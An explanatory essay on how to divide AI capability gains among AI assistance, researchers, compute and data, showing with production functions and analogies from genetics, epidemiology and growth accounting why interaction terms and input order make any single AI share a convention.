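# Splitting AI Capability Gains Between AI Assistance, Researchers, Compute and Data

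## What it means to ask how much of a gain is due to AI

Companies that develop large AI models now use their existing models to help develop the next ones. These models write code, run experiments and produce some of the data used to train their successors. Over the same years, the companies have also bought far more computing power ("compute"), hired more researchers and learned to prepare better data. Attributing a capability gain means dividing it among these causes, and in particular stating how much of it is due to AI. This is difficult because the causes depend on each other, and the gain itself doesn't show how much each contributed.

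### How a new model is made

Most of the work on a new model comes before the training run that produces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step cycle in which researchers think of ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Designing an experiment means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating a dataset. Running a large one means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure.

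The ideas that survive go into the final training run, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

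AI does more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude also runs experiments toward a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

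In mid-2026, people still mostly chose what to work on. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

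### The inputs and their overlap

AI development has four inputs: research labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Research labour is the effective amount of thinking, coding and analysis done by people and AI together. Experiment compute, also called R&D compute, is the computing power used to test research ideas, while training compute is used to train the model the company finally keeps. AI assistance is the work that existing models do in developing new ones. It is treated as a multiplier on research labour because the same staff can do more research with AI.

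Splitting a gain among AI assistance, researchers, compute and data is a convention, and these inputs overlap more than their names suggest. AI assistance runs on compute. The agents in the supervision project worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 worth of compute. Chips that serve coding agents are also unavailable for experiments. If a company doubles its chips and gives half of them to agents, the added chips could be counted as compute, research labour, or some of each.

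AI output also becomes training data, so the contributions of AI assistance and data overlap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) already listed generating training data among the ways companies used AI to speed up their research. The overlap may be large. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that most of the recent improvement in training methods might be improvement in data, much of it synthetic. A related technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and was trained with 3 percent of the compute used to train that model. If Claude writes a million practice problems and the next model is better for them, one could reasonably credit the gain to either the data or the AI.

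The AI model that helps researchers this year is a product of last year's researchers, chips and data, so any gain credited to AI also comes partly, if indirectly, from those earlier inputs.

### Capability gains and effective compute

A capability gain is either the rise in a chosen measure of model ability between two dates or the rise in how fast that measure grows each year. The dispute in 2026 is about the second kind of gain, specifically how much faster models are improving than before and why.

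The answer depends partly on how capability is measured. Pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan points out. If AI assistance made reinforcement learning ten times as productive and changed nothing else, a company that measured its gains by pretraining loss would record no gain. Its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, would probably rise a good deal.

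Researchers often think in terms of effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the "compute efficiency gain". If a new training method lets a lab reach its old level of ability with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3. If the lab also doubles its training compute, its effective compute grows to 3 × 2 = 6 times what it was. With the old method, the lab would have needed six times its original compute to get a model this good.

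The multiplication is a simplification, because an efficiency gain can itself depend on the size of the training run. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI's newsletter discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

The efficiency gain also has its own causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes effective compute as the product of training compute and what Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". Researchers find these multipliers, and they need experiment compute to test their ideas. AI assistance therefore affects benchmark results indirectly. It increases research labour, which combines with experiment compute to produce better methods, and those methods combine with training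 compute to produce a more capable model.

### A production function

Economists describe such a chain with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. For an AI lab, the inputs are research labour (L) and experiment compute (K), and the output is the yearly growth in capability, F(L, K).

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A lab makes progress in steps of equal size. Each step takes six months of work by researchers, followed by six months of experiments, so the lab takes one step a year. Set L and K to 1 at this starting point. More labour shortens the researchers' part to 6/L months, and more compute shortens the experiments to 6/K months. A step then takes 6/L + 6/K months, and the number of steps in a year is 12 divided by that sum:

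F = 12 / (6/L + 6/K) = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Now AI assistance raises research labour from 1 to 8, and the lab increases its experiment compute from 1 to 2. The formula gives growth at the start, at the end, and in the two cases where only one change happens.

| Situation | L | K | Researchers' work | Experiments | Growth F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| AI assistance alone | 8 | 1 | 0.75 months | 6 months | 1.78 |
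| More compute alone | 1 | 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.33 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 0.75 months | 3 months | 3.2 |

Growth rises by 2.2, from 1 to 3.2. AI assistance alone would have added 0.78 and compute alone 0.33, which sum to 1.11. The other 1.09, about half of the gain, requires both, because with AI but the old compute, researchers finish their work in three weeks and then wait half a year for their experiments.

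The formula is a simplified model that leaves out data and training compute. It also assumes that researchers stop thinking while their experiments run, which they don't in real labs. Finally, it sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.5, but the value for real AI research is disputed.

### Speed, share of the work and share of the gain

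Public discussion tends to conflate three quantities that require different evidence: how fast capability is growing, how much of the work AI does, and how much of the growth is due to AI.

Speed is the easiest to establish, because one can plot scores against dates without knowing what caused them. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025, most of a year after the acceleration began, so the growth rate can nearly double with little help from AI-written code.

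The share of the work that AI does is measured with records and surveys. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Even within one company, such figures vary widely depending on what is counted. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output from Mythos Preview, and the company thought the true increase was somewhat lower.

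Working out the AI's share of a gain requires an estimate of what growth would have been without the AI, and no record contains that. Anthropic made such a judgment about Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", in a passage that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes. Anthropic added that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. A count of AI-written lines could not confirm or refute that conclusion.

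A hypothetical example shows how much the two shares can differ. Labs A and B both start with L = 1, K = 1 and growth of 1. A year later, AI writes 80 percent of the code at both labs, and growth at both has risen to 1.78.

In Lab A, people write as much code as before, and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, nearly all for dashboards and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Research labour stays at about 1. The lab has also bought eight times as much experiment compute, and F(1, 8) = 1.78, so AI's share of the gain is close to zero. In Lab B, compute has not changed, but AI writes the code that researchers used to wait for, debugs it and analyses the results. This raises research labour to 8, and since F(8, 1) is also 1.78, the whole gain is due to AI. These answers don't require a theory of attribution because only one input changed in each lab. When both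 inputs change, as in the running example, AI's share could lie anywhere between these two extremes, and working it out requires such a theory.

Lab A exaggerates a real pattern. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code, which raises AI's share of the lines while output barely rises. Its guess is that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 percent of the code.

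Even a reliable figure for productivity has to be converted into an effect on AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone at a lab did everything four times as fast and experiment compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. This estimate uses the post's preferred production function. The post attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Other weights for labour that the post considers somewhat plausible would put the result between about 1.3 and 2.1.

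Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guessed in November 2026 that perhaps about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration was due to AI. This figure is a share of a gain, but it could also be confused with the share of code that Claude writes, because the two percentages happen to be similar.

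### What a threshold would do with the answer

Regulators and companies care about the cause of growth because it affects how growth will continue. A lab that grows faster because it bought more chips must buy still more to speed up again. If it grows faster because its models do the research, the better models that result may speed up the research further. Chan and colleagues describe this loop as one way automation could accelerate progress, but note that compute shortages could dampen it. They also worry about oversight, because automated researchers produce more code and decisions than people can easily review. They write that policymakers may need measurements to set regulatory thresholds that match the actual pace of automation.

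A rule about compute alone would be easier to enforce. Anthropic counts compute among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But Forethought argues that if software improves fast enough, a limit on hardware will soon stop being a reliable limit on what models can do.

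This is why there is interest in an attribution threshold, a rule that applies once the amount or share of a capability gain credited to AI assistance passes a set level. Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar rule, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. A company that crosses the threshold might have to report to a regulator, add safeguards or stop training. Applying such a rule requires measuring how much of a gain is due to AI, and in the running example the method determines whether the lab crosses the threshold. Suppose the rule applies when AI assistance at least doubles growth. Measured with the old compute, AI raises growth from 1 to 1.78, which is below the threshold. Measured with the new compute, AI raises growth from 1.33 to 3.2, a factor of 2.4, which is above it.

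## Complements and the conditions for a clean split

In the running example, whether AI doubles the lab's growth depends on how much compute the lab has, because each input is worth more when there is more of the other. Economists call such inputs complements, and they use the word in a weaker and a stronger sense. Even when inputs are complements only in the weaker sense, a gain in growth can't be split cleanly between them.

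### Two senses of complement

The weaker sense concerns marginal products. The marginal product of compute is the extra growth a lab gets from increasing compute alone by a small amount. Labour and compute have a positive cross effect if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. In the running example, doubling compute adds 0.33 to growth if research labour is still 1, but 1.42 if AI has raised it to 8. The faster experiments shorten a step from 12 months to 9 without AI (25 percent), and from 6.75 months to 3.75 with it (44 percent).

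The stronger sense depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in the early 1930s, as Fonseca, in *The Elasticity of Substitution*, recounts. It measures how far the mix of inputs changes, at constant output, when the ratio of their marginal products changes:

σ = (% change in L/K) ÷ (% change in F<sub>K</sub>/F<sub>L</sub>)

Here F<sub>L</sub> and F<sub>K</sub> are the marginal products of labour and compute. Suppose researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute. A cost-minimising lab shifts toward compute until F<sub>L</sub>/F<sub>K</sub> matches the new price ratio. It ends up with about 10 percent more compute per unit of labour if σ is 1, but only about 5 percent more if σ is 0.5, because compute is then a poor replacement for researchers. Inputs are strong complements when σ is below 1.

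In the running example, F<sub>K</sub>/F<sub>L</sub> equals (L/K)². If labour per unit of compute doubles, compute becomes four times as valuable relative to labour, so σ is 0.5.

A formula that Hicks gave in 1932 connects the two senses. It holds under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output:

σ = (F<sub>L</sub> × F<sub>K</sub>) ÷ (F × F<sub>LK</sub>)

The last term, F<sub>LK</sub>, is the cross effect, the rate at which the marginal product of labour rises as compute increases. Everything else on the right is positive, so the cross effect is positive whenever σ is finite. Two inputs can therefore be good substitutes, with a σ of 2 or 5, and still be complements in the weaker sense. Hicks (1989), in *The Assumption of Constant Returns to Scale*, later gave the two relations separate names. He noted that two inputs, when there are no others, are both "q-complements",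 the weaker sense, and "p-substitutes", meaning that a firm uses more of one when the other becomes more expensive.

If compute and labour are substitutes in AI research, the attribution problem is smaller, but some cross effect remains unless they are perfect substitutes. People often overlook this when they argue about whether the two are substitutes or complements, and assume that a finding of "substitutes" would make attribution easy.

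The stronger sense, σ below 1, matters because it limits the growth that extra labour can produce with a fixed stock of compute. With K at 1, growth in the running example can never exceed 2, because each step needs six months of experiments however fast the researchers work. When σ is 1 or more, extra labour can raise growth without limit, although each further unit adds less than the one before (unless the inputs are perfect substitutes).

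### The CES family

The running example belongs to a family of production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this family to describe how AI companies combine research compute and cognitive labour. In the notation used here, it is

F(L, K) = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

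The weight γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. When γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/L + 1/K). Changing σ while keeping the weights equal gives three reference cases.

If σ is infinite, labour and compute are perfect substitutes and F = (L + K)/2. Each unit of labour then adds half a unit of growth, however much compute the lab has. Raising L from 1 to 8 while K stays at 1 increases growth from 1 to 4.5.

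If σ is 1, F is the Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced in 1928. With equal weights, F = √(L × K), so doubling labour multiplies growth by 1.41 at any level of compute. The same increase in labour takes growth to 2.83.

As σ approaches 0, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions and F approaches the smaller of L and K. Raising labour to 8 then leaves F at 1, because compute is still 1.

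The family is convenient, but real research may not fit it. As Fonseca explains, σ can differ from point to point on a production function, so a lab might find compute easy to replace when it has plenty and hard to replace when it has little. AI development has at least four inputs, and with three or more, economists have several rival definitions of the elasticity. The same pair of inputs can be substitutes under one definition and complements under another.

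### When a gain splits cleanly

The condition for a clean split needs no particular production function. Let L₀ and K₀ be the inputs at the first date and L₁ and K₁ the inputs at the second. Each input has a solo effect, which is what it would have added if the other had not changed:

A = F(L₁, K₀) − F(L₀, K₀) for AI assistance

C = F(L₀, K₁) − F(L₀, K₀) for compute

Subtracting both from the whole gain, F(L₁, K₁) − F(L₀, K₀), leaves an interaction term:

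I = F(L₁, K₁) − F(L₁, K₀) − F(L₀, K₁) + F(L₀, K₀)

So the gain is A + C + I, which in the running example is 0.78 + 0.33 + 1.09 = 2.2. Epidemiologists calculate I in the same way for two causes of a disease, such as smoking and asbestos, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the "interaction contrast".

A clean split would credit AI assistance with a part of the gain that depends only on labour, and compute with a part that depends only on compute. Such a split exists, and is unique, if and only if I is zero.

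Suppose first that the gain is separable, meaning it splits cleanly. Growth is then a sum, F = a(L) + b(K), and AI assistance adds a(L₁) − a(L₀) with either the old compute or the new. So F(L₁, K₁) − F(L₀, K₁) equals F(L₁, K₀) − F(L₀, K₀), and moving everything to one side gives I = 0.

If I is zero, the gain is A + C. AI assistance adds A at either level of compute, and compute adds C at either level of labour, so the split is unique.

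If I is not zero, AI assistance adds A with the old compute and A + I with the new. If we credit AI assistance with A + λI and compute with C + (1 − λ)I, the two parts add up to the total gain for any λ from 0 to 1. The production function determines A, C and I, but not λ. Adding the inputs one at a time, for example, gives all of I to the input added last.

Asking which input made the other more productive doesn't settle which one should get credit for the interaction term, because each raised the other's contribution by the same amount. AI assistance adds 1.87 with the new compute and 0.78 with the old, a difference of 1.09. The new compute adds 1.42 with AI assistance and 0.33 without it, which is also a difference of 1.09.

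More inputs make the problem worse. When research labour, experiment compute, training compute and data all change, the gain has 15 terms. Four are solo effects, and the other 11 are joint effects of two or more inputs.

### Levels and logarithms

The condition for a clean split depends on the scale used to measure growth. With the Cobb-Douglas function F = √(L × K), the example lab's growth rises from 1 to 4. AI assistance alone would have raised it to 2.83, a gain of 1.83, and compute alone to 1.41, a gain of 0.41. The remaining 0.76, about a quarter of the total gain of 3, is the interaction term.

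Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log F = ½ log L + ½ log K. Growth doubled twice. AI assistance accounts for one and a half doublings and compute for half a doubling, so AI's share is exactly 75 percent. Each contribution is the same regardless of which input increased first or the level of the other input.

AI assistance accounts for 75 percent of the doublings, but not for 75 percent of the 3 units of growth, which would be 2.25. It adds 1.83 units with the old compute and 2.59 with the new. Logarithms give a unique split of growth measured in multiples, but they don't settle how to split the amount added.

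Two inputs do not interact on the logarithmic scale when the multiple they produce together equals the product of the multiples they produce separately. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the corresponding test for two medical treatments. The table applies both tests to the equal-weight CES family, with L rising from 1 to 8, K rising from 1 to 2, and growth starting at 1 in every row. The last column divides the joint multiple by the product of the separate ones, so 1 means no interaction on the logarithmic scale.

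| σ | AI alone | Compute alone | Both | Interaction term | Share of the gain | Joint multiple ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 4.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 0% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 3.20 | 1.09 | 49% | 1.35 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 2 |

Levels work only in the first row and logarithms only in the third. Below an elasticity of 1, the inputs interact on both scales. Hicks's formula explains why. Under constant returns, the cross effect in log F is

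(F<sub>L</sub> × F<sub>K</sub> / F²) × (1/σ − 1)

This is zero when σ is 1, negative when σ is larger and positive when it is smaller. So the stronger sense of "complement" is the weaker sense applied to logarithms. It also explains why AI at least doubled the lab's growth only with the new compute, where its multiple was 1.35 times as large as with the old. Under Cobb-Douglas, the multiple would have been 2.83 in both cases, so AI would have more than doubled growth with either the old or the new compute.

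No production function allows a clean split in both levels and logarithms unless one of the inputs does nothing. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the equivalent result for medicine. If there is no interaction in levels, F(L₁, K₁) = F(L₁, K₀) + F(L₀, K₁) − F(L₀, K₀). If there is no interaction in logarithms, F(L₁, K₁) × F(L₀, K₀) = F(L₁, K₀) × F(L₀, K₁). Substituting the first equation into the second gives A × C = 0, where A and C are the effects of raising each input alone, so at least one of these effects is zero.

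In the running example, the gain can also be split on a scale of time, because the time each step takes is a sum, 6/L + 6/K months. It falls from 12 months to 3.75. AI assistance saves 5.25 of the 8.25 months and compute saves 3, so AI's share of the time saved is 64 percent. Raising F to the power ρ gives an additive scale like this for every CES function with σ above 0 except Cobb-Douglas, but choosing the scale requires knowing σ. The growth gained from saving a month also depends on how long the step took before. Cutting 5.25 months from a 12-month step adds 0.78 to growth, while cutting them from a 9-month step adds 1.87.

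When two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, no change of scale makes their separate effects add up to their joint effect. Increasing either input alone does nothing, while increasing both doubles growth, and the two separate effects remain zero on any scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* reports a related limit in genetics, where an interaction survives every change of scale if a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

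Which scale is better can depend on the purpose of the measurement. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with disorders of child development, recommends differences for public health, where the number of cases matters, and multiples for causes that act in successive stages. AI development also has stages, because better methods multiply the value of training compute. If a lab's methods become 3 times as efficient and its training compute doubles, on a logarithmic scale the methods account for 61 percent of the sixfold rise in effective compute. This split is clean only if the efficiency gain is the same for training runs of every size, and the Transformer's gain varied with size. The split also doesn't show how much of the threefold improvement in methods came from AI assistance, which may be a strong complement to the other inputs behind that improvement.

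### Bricklayers, mortar and corn

Geneticists had a version of this argument long before AI companies did. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) objected to the way colleagues divided human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each lays. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. For the same reason, he thought it absurd to divide a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

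The two walls correspond to the two ends of the CES family. Two bricklayers are perfect substitutes, while bricks and mortar are used in roughly fixed proportions. Lewontin concluded that one can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if the causes are "utterly independent". This is a little too strong, because under Cobb-Douglas, which lies between the two ends, the causes depend on each other but a gain measured in doublings still divides cleanly.

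It is impossible to say how much of one person's height is due to genes, so researchers asked how much of the variation in height across a population went with variation in genes. Lewontin's main target was this substitute question. He showed that the answer depends on which genes and environments the population contains. It is a "local analysis", and it can change completely when the environment changes.

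The same would happen in a comparison of AI labs. Suppose every lab in a group has compute of 1, and half have AI assistance (L = 8) while the other half do not (L = 1). AI accounts for all the variation in their growth, and the gap in growth between the two halves is 0.78. If every lab has compute of 8 instead, AI still accounts for all the variation, but the gap is 6.22. The first comparison would poorly predict AI's effect in the second group, and neither comparison would show that compute affects growth.

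Lewontin also answered the defence that a sum is a good first approximation. The approximation is good for small changes, so an attribution can work well from one week to the next but fail badly over a year of fast change. If labour and compute each rise by 1 percent from the starting point of the running example, the interaction term is about 0.5 percent of the gain. When labour rises eightfold and compute doubles, it is about half of the gain.

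The philosopher Elliott Sober made the argument more precise by asking why it seems not to apply in physics. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) considers a particle that gravity and electricity accelerate together. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add up to the total. The total can be split between the two causes, even though they act together on one object, because each force can be calculated without knowing the other. The contribution of genes to height can't be calculated separately in this way, because no law gives the height that genes would produce without an environment.

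Sober's other example concerns corn, and Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, develops it with made-up numbers. The best of three strains grows 10 cm taller than the worst with any fertiliser, and the best of three fertilisers adds 60 cm more than the worst to any strain. Changing from the worst combination to the best raises the plant's height from 75 cm to 145 cm, and the 70 cm gain divides cleanly into 10 cm from the strain and 60 cm from the fertiliser. The full 145 cm can't be divided this way because there would be no plant without both genes and an environment, so Northcott credits each with all 145 cm.

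If there is no interaction term, we can therefore split only the difference between two situations. In AI, this could at best show how much of last year's gain was due to AI assistance. Asking what share of a model's entire ability is due to AI assistance would still be meaningless, like asking how many inches of a person's height are due to genes, because there would be no model without researchers or without compute.

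Sober concluded that different sciences understand the apportioning of causes differently. Northcott disagrees and proposes that all of them define a cause's contribution as the effect with the cause in place minus the effect under a stated alternative. Apportioning looks easier in physics only because the alternative, such as no gravity, is usually obvious. The definition is useful because anyone who says that AI added 0.78 or 1.87 has to state the level of compute assumed. But it does not divide the total among the causes. Genes and environment are each credited with all 145 cm of a plant's height, and Northcott sees no paradox in that because their joint effect is also 145 cm.

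### Reporting the interaction or sharing it

One objection is that the interaction term is a minor problem, because a lab could report it on a separate line, as epidemiologists routinely do. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) includes methods for attributing effects to interactions. *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*, a study of Korean workers, reports the "attributable proportion" due to interaction, which is the interaction term divided by the total risk of people exposed to both factors. For the example lab, this proportion is 1.09/3.2, or 34 percent of its final growth.

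A three-part report describes the gain better than a single share does. It would show that 35 percent of the lab's gain came from AI assistance alone, 15 percent from compute alone and the remaining 50 percent from the two together. It would also settle some legal cases. A rule that applies when AI's share of the gain passes 30 percent would cover this lab however one divides the joint part, and a rule set at 90 percent would not. For any threshold between 35 and 85 percent, the answer depends on how the joint part is divided, which the report does not specify.

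The three numbers are also hard to obtain. A lab observes its growth at the start and at the end, but never with AI and the old compute, or with the new compute and no AI. It has to estimate both cases from a production function, and Whitfill and Wu got elasticities on opposite sides of 1 from the same companies, depending on how they specified the model. The size of the joint part also depends on the scale. In the running example, it is 49 percent of the gain measured in levels, 26 percent in logarithms and zero in months per step.

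The other option is to divide the joint part by convention. Dividing it equally gives AI 60 percent of the lab's gain, while dividing it in proportion to the solo effects gives AI 70 percent. Both conventions sound fair and account for the whole gain, but a rule with a threshold of two thirds would apply to the lab only under the proportional split. More data about the lab could not show which convention is right, because both are consistent with the same facts about what the lab did and what it would have done.

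A convention for splitting gains is not arbitrary if it serves a purpose, but that purpose may call for something other than a share. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) imagine that one co-author had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. To the question of who contributed more, they reply, "contributed more what?" The co-author with the idea might deserve gratitude, but she might also be the fair person to ask for revisions, because she has done so little of the work. They recommend using the relevant quantity directly and dropping the overall degree of contribution. Following this advice, a regulator who worries that AI could speed up research without new chips would ask for growth with AI and the old compute, which is 1.78 in the running example, and would not need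 to decide which input gets credit for the other 1.09.

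## Why the order of the inputs changes each share

Someone who still wants a single share for AI can add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the rise in growth that follows. These credits add up to the total rise, whatever the production function. But the input added last gets the whole interaction term, so each share depends on the order.

### Adding the inputs one at a time

In the running example, if we add AI assistance first, it raises growth from 1 to 1.78. AI gets credit for 0.78, or 35 percent of the total gain of 2.2. Doubling the compute then raises growth to 3.2, and compute gets credit for the remaining 1.42, or 65 percent.

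In the other order, doubling compute raises growth from 1 to 1.33, so compute gets 0.33, or 15 percent. AI assistance then raises growth from 1.33 to 3.2 and gets 1.87, or 85 percent. The lab, its inputs and its growth are the same in both calculations.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how easily labour and compute replace each other. The table shows the same input changes under four production functions.

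| Production function | Total gain | AI's share if added first | AI's share if added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 4 | 88% | 88% |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal exponents | 3 | 61% | 86% |
| Running example | 2.2 | 35% | 85% |
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Over the first three rows, AI's share falls from 88 to 35 percent when it is added first but barely changes when it is added last. An analyst who always adds AI last would therefore hardly notice whether labour and compute are substitutes or strong complements, even though this greatly affects the share found by an analyst who always adds AI first.

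When inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, the last one added gets all the credit. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this with instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. If we pour water onto the powder, the pleasure of drinking the coffee is credited to the water, but if we stir powder into the water, it is credited to the powder.

Banks face the same problem when they explain why a new stress-test forecast differs from the previous one. They replace the old inputs with the new ones in sequence, a process they call a walk. According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), the amounts credited to the inputs add up to the full difference in any order, but each amount generally changes with the order.

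There are n! (n factorial) orders in which n inputs can be added, so the four inputs to AI development can be added in 24 orders. The credit an input receives depends only on which of the other three are already in place, so each input can receive up to eight different amounts.

Extra inputs also make the range harder to predict. Suppose the lab's research labour rises to 8 because AI makes each researcher four times as productive and the lab doubles its staff. Compute doubles as before, so the total gain is still 2.2, but now it has three causes.

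| Already in place when AI is added | Growth before AI | Growth after AI | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.60 | 27% |
| New staff | 1.33 | 1.78 | 20% |
| New compute | 1.33 | 2.67 | 61% |
| New staff and new compute | 2 | 3.20 | 55% |

AI's lowest and highest shares both occur when it is added second. New compute makes AI more valuable because the added compute shortens the experiments that researchers wait for. New staff make AI less valuable while compute is scarce, because they have already removed part of the delay that AI would have removed. Calculating AI's share only for when it is added first or last would give a range of 27 to 55 percent, which is too narrow at both ends.

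### Growth accounting and the chain rule

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain why countries grow richer. In 1957 Robert Solow derived a way to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology, as Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, recounts. The method is called growth accounting, and its central formula is

growth of output = s<sub>L</sub> × growth of labour + s<sub>K</sub> × growth of capital + residual

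The weights s<sub>L</sub> and s<sub>K</sub> are labour's and capital's shares of national income. If employers pay each input the value of its marginal product, a weight also equals the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, labour earns two thirds of income and grows by 1 percent, and capital earns one third and grows by 3 percent. Labour then accounts for 0.67 percentage points of output growth and capital for 1. The remaining 1.33 points are the residual, which Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance" and which economists usually attribute to better technology.

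The formula describes growth at one moment. The weights can change over a longer period, so economists apply the formula moment by moment and add up the results, which gives a Divisia index. The index can depend on the path, meaning the series of input combinations the economy passes through from start to finish.

Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, worked out when the index for the residual has a unique value. There must be a production function whose marginal products match the prices used as weights, and in the standard case that function must have constant returns to scale. If these conditions fail, an economy could leave its starting point by one path and return by another without the index returning to its starting value. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, describes growth-accounting estimates as "local" to the path the economy followed.

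Under Hulten's conditions, the total is the same along every path, but its division among the inputs can vary. The running example meets these conditions. Its growth rises by 2.2 along every path, but AI's share of that rise can be 35 or 85 percent, depending on the path. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026), a paper on the scores used to rank items, proves that the amounts credited to the separate inputs are independent of the path exactly when all the cross effects are zero everywhere. This extends the condition for a clean split between two dates to every path between them.

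The problem is clearest for a lab that ends where it started. Suppose a lab doubles its compute, adopts AI, sells the extra chips and then gives up AI. Compute is credited with 0.33 when the lab doubles it, but loses 1.42 when the lab sells the extra chips, because the lab now has AI. AI is credited with 1.87 when the lab adopts it, but loses only 0.78 when the lab gives it up, because the extra chips are gone. Growth is back at 1, yet AI is credited with a net gain of 1.09 and compute with a net loss of 1.09. Each repetition of the cycle would add another 1.09 to both the gain and the loss.

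Economists who study links between industries had the same difficulty with data that come only every few years. They explain a change in, say, an industry's wage bill by changing its determinants one at a time, a method called structural decomposition analysis. In *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, Dietzenbacher and Los (1998) applied it to the Netherlands between 1986 and 1992, using four determinants: labour cost per unit of output, technology, the mix of final demand and the level of final demand. They calculated the decomposition for all 24 possible orders.

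*Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory* (de Boer, 2006) reports some of their results. Labour costs among economic advisers rose by 166 percent. Depending on the decomposition, the level of final demand accounted for 16 to 34 percent of that rise, and technology for 44 to 58 percent. An economist who calculated only one decomposition would have reported a precise figure for each share, with no sign of these ranges.

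Dietzenbacher and Los also tested a common shortcut, which weights the change in each determinant by the midpoint values of the others. The resulting parts added up almost exactly to the total. They warned that the shortcut "only conceals the problem", because a small remainder does not make the division unique.
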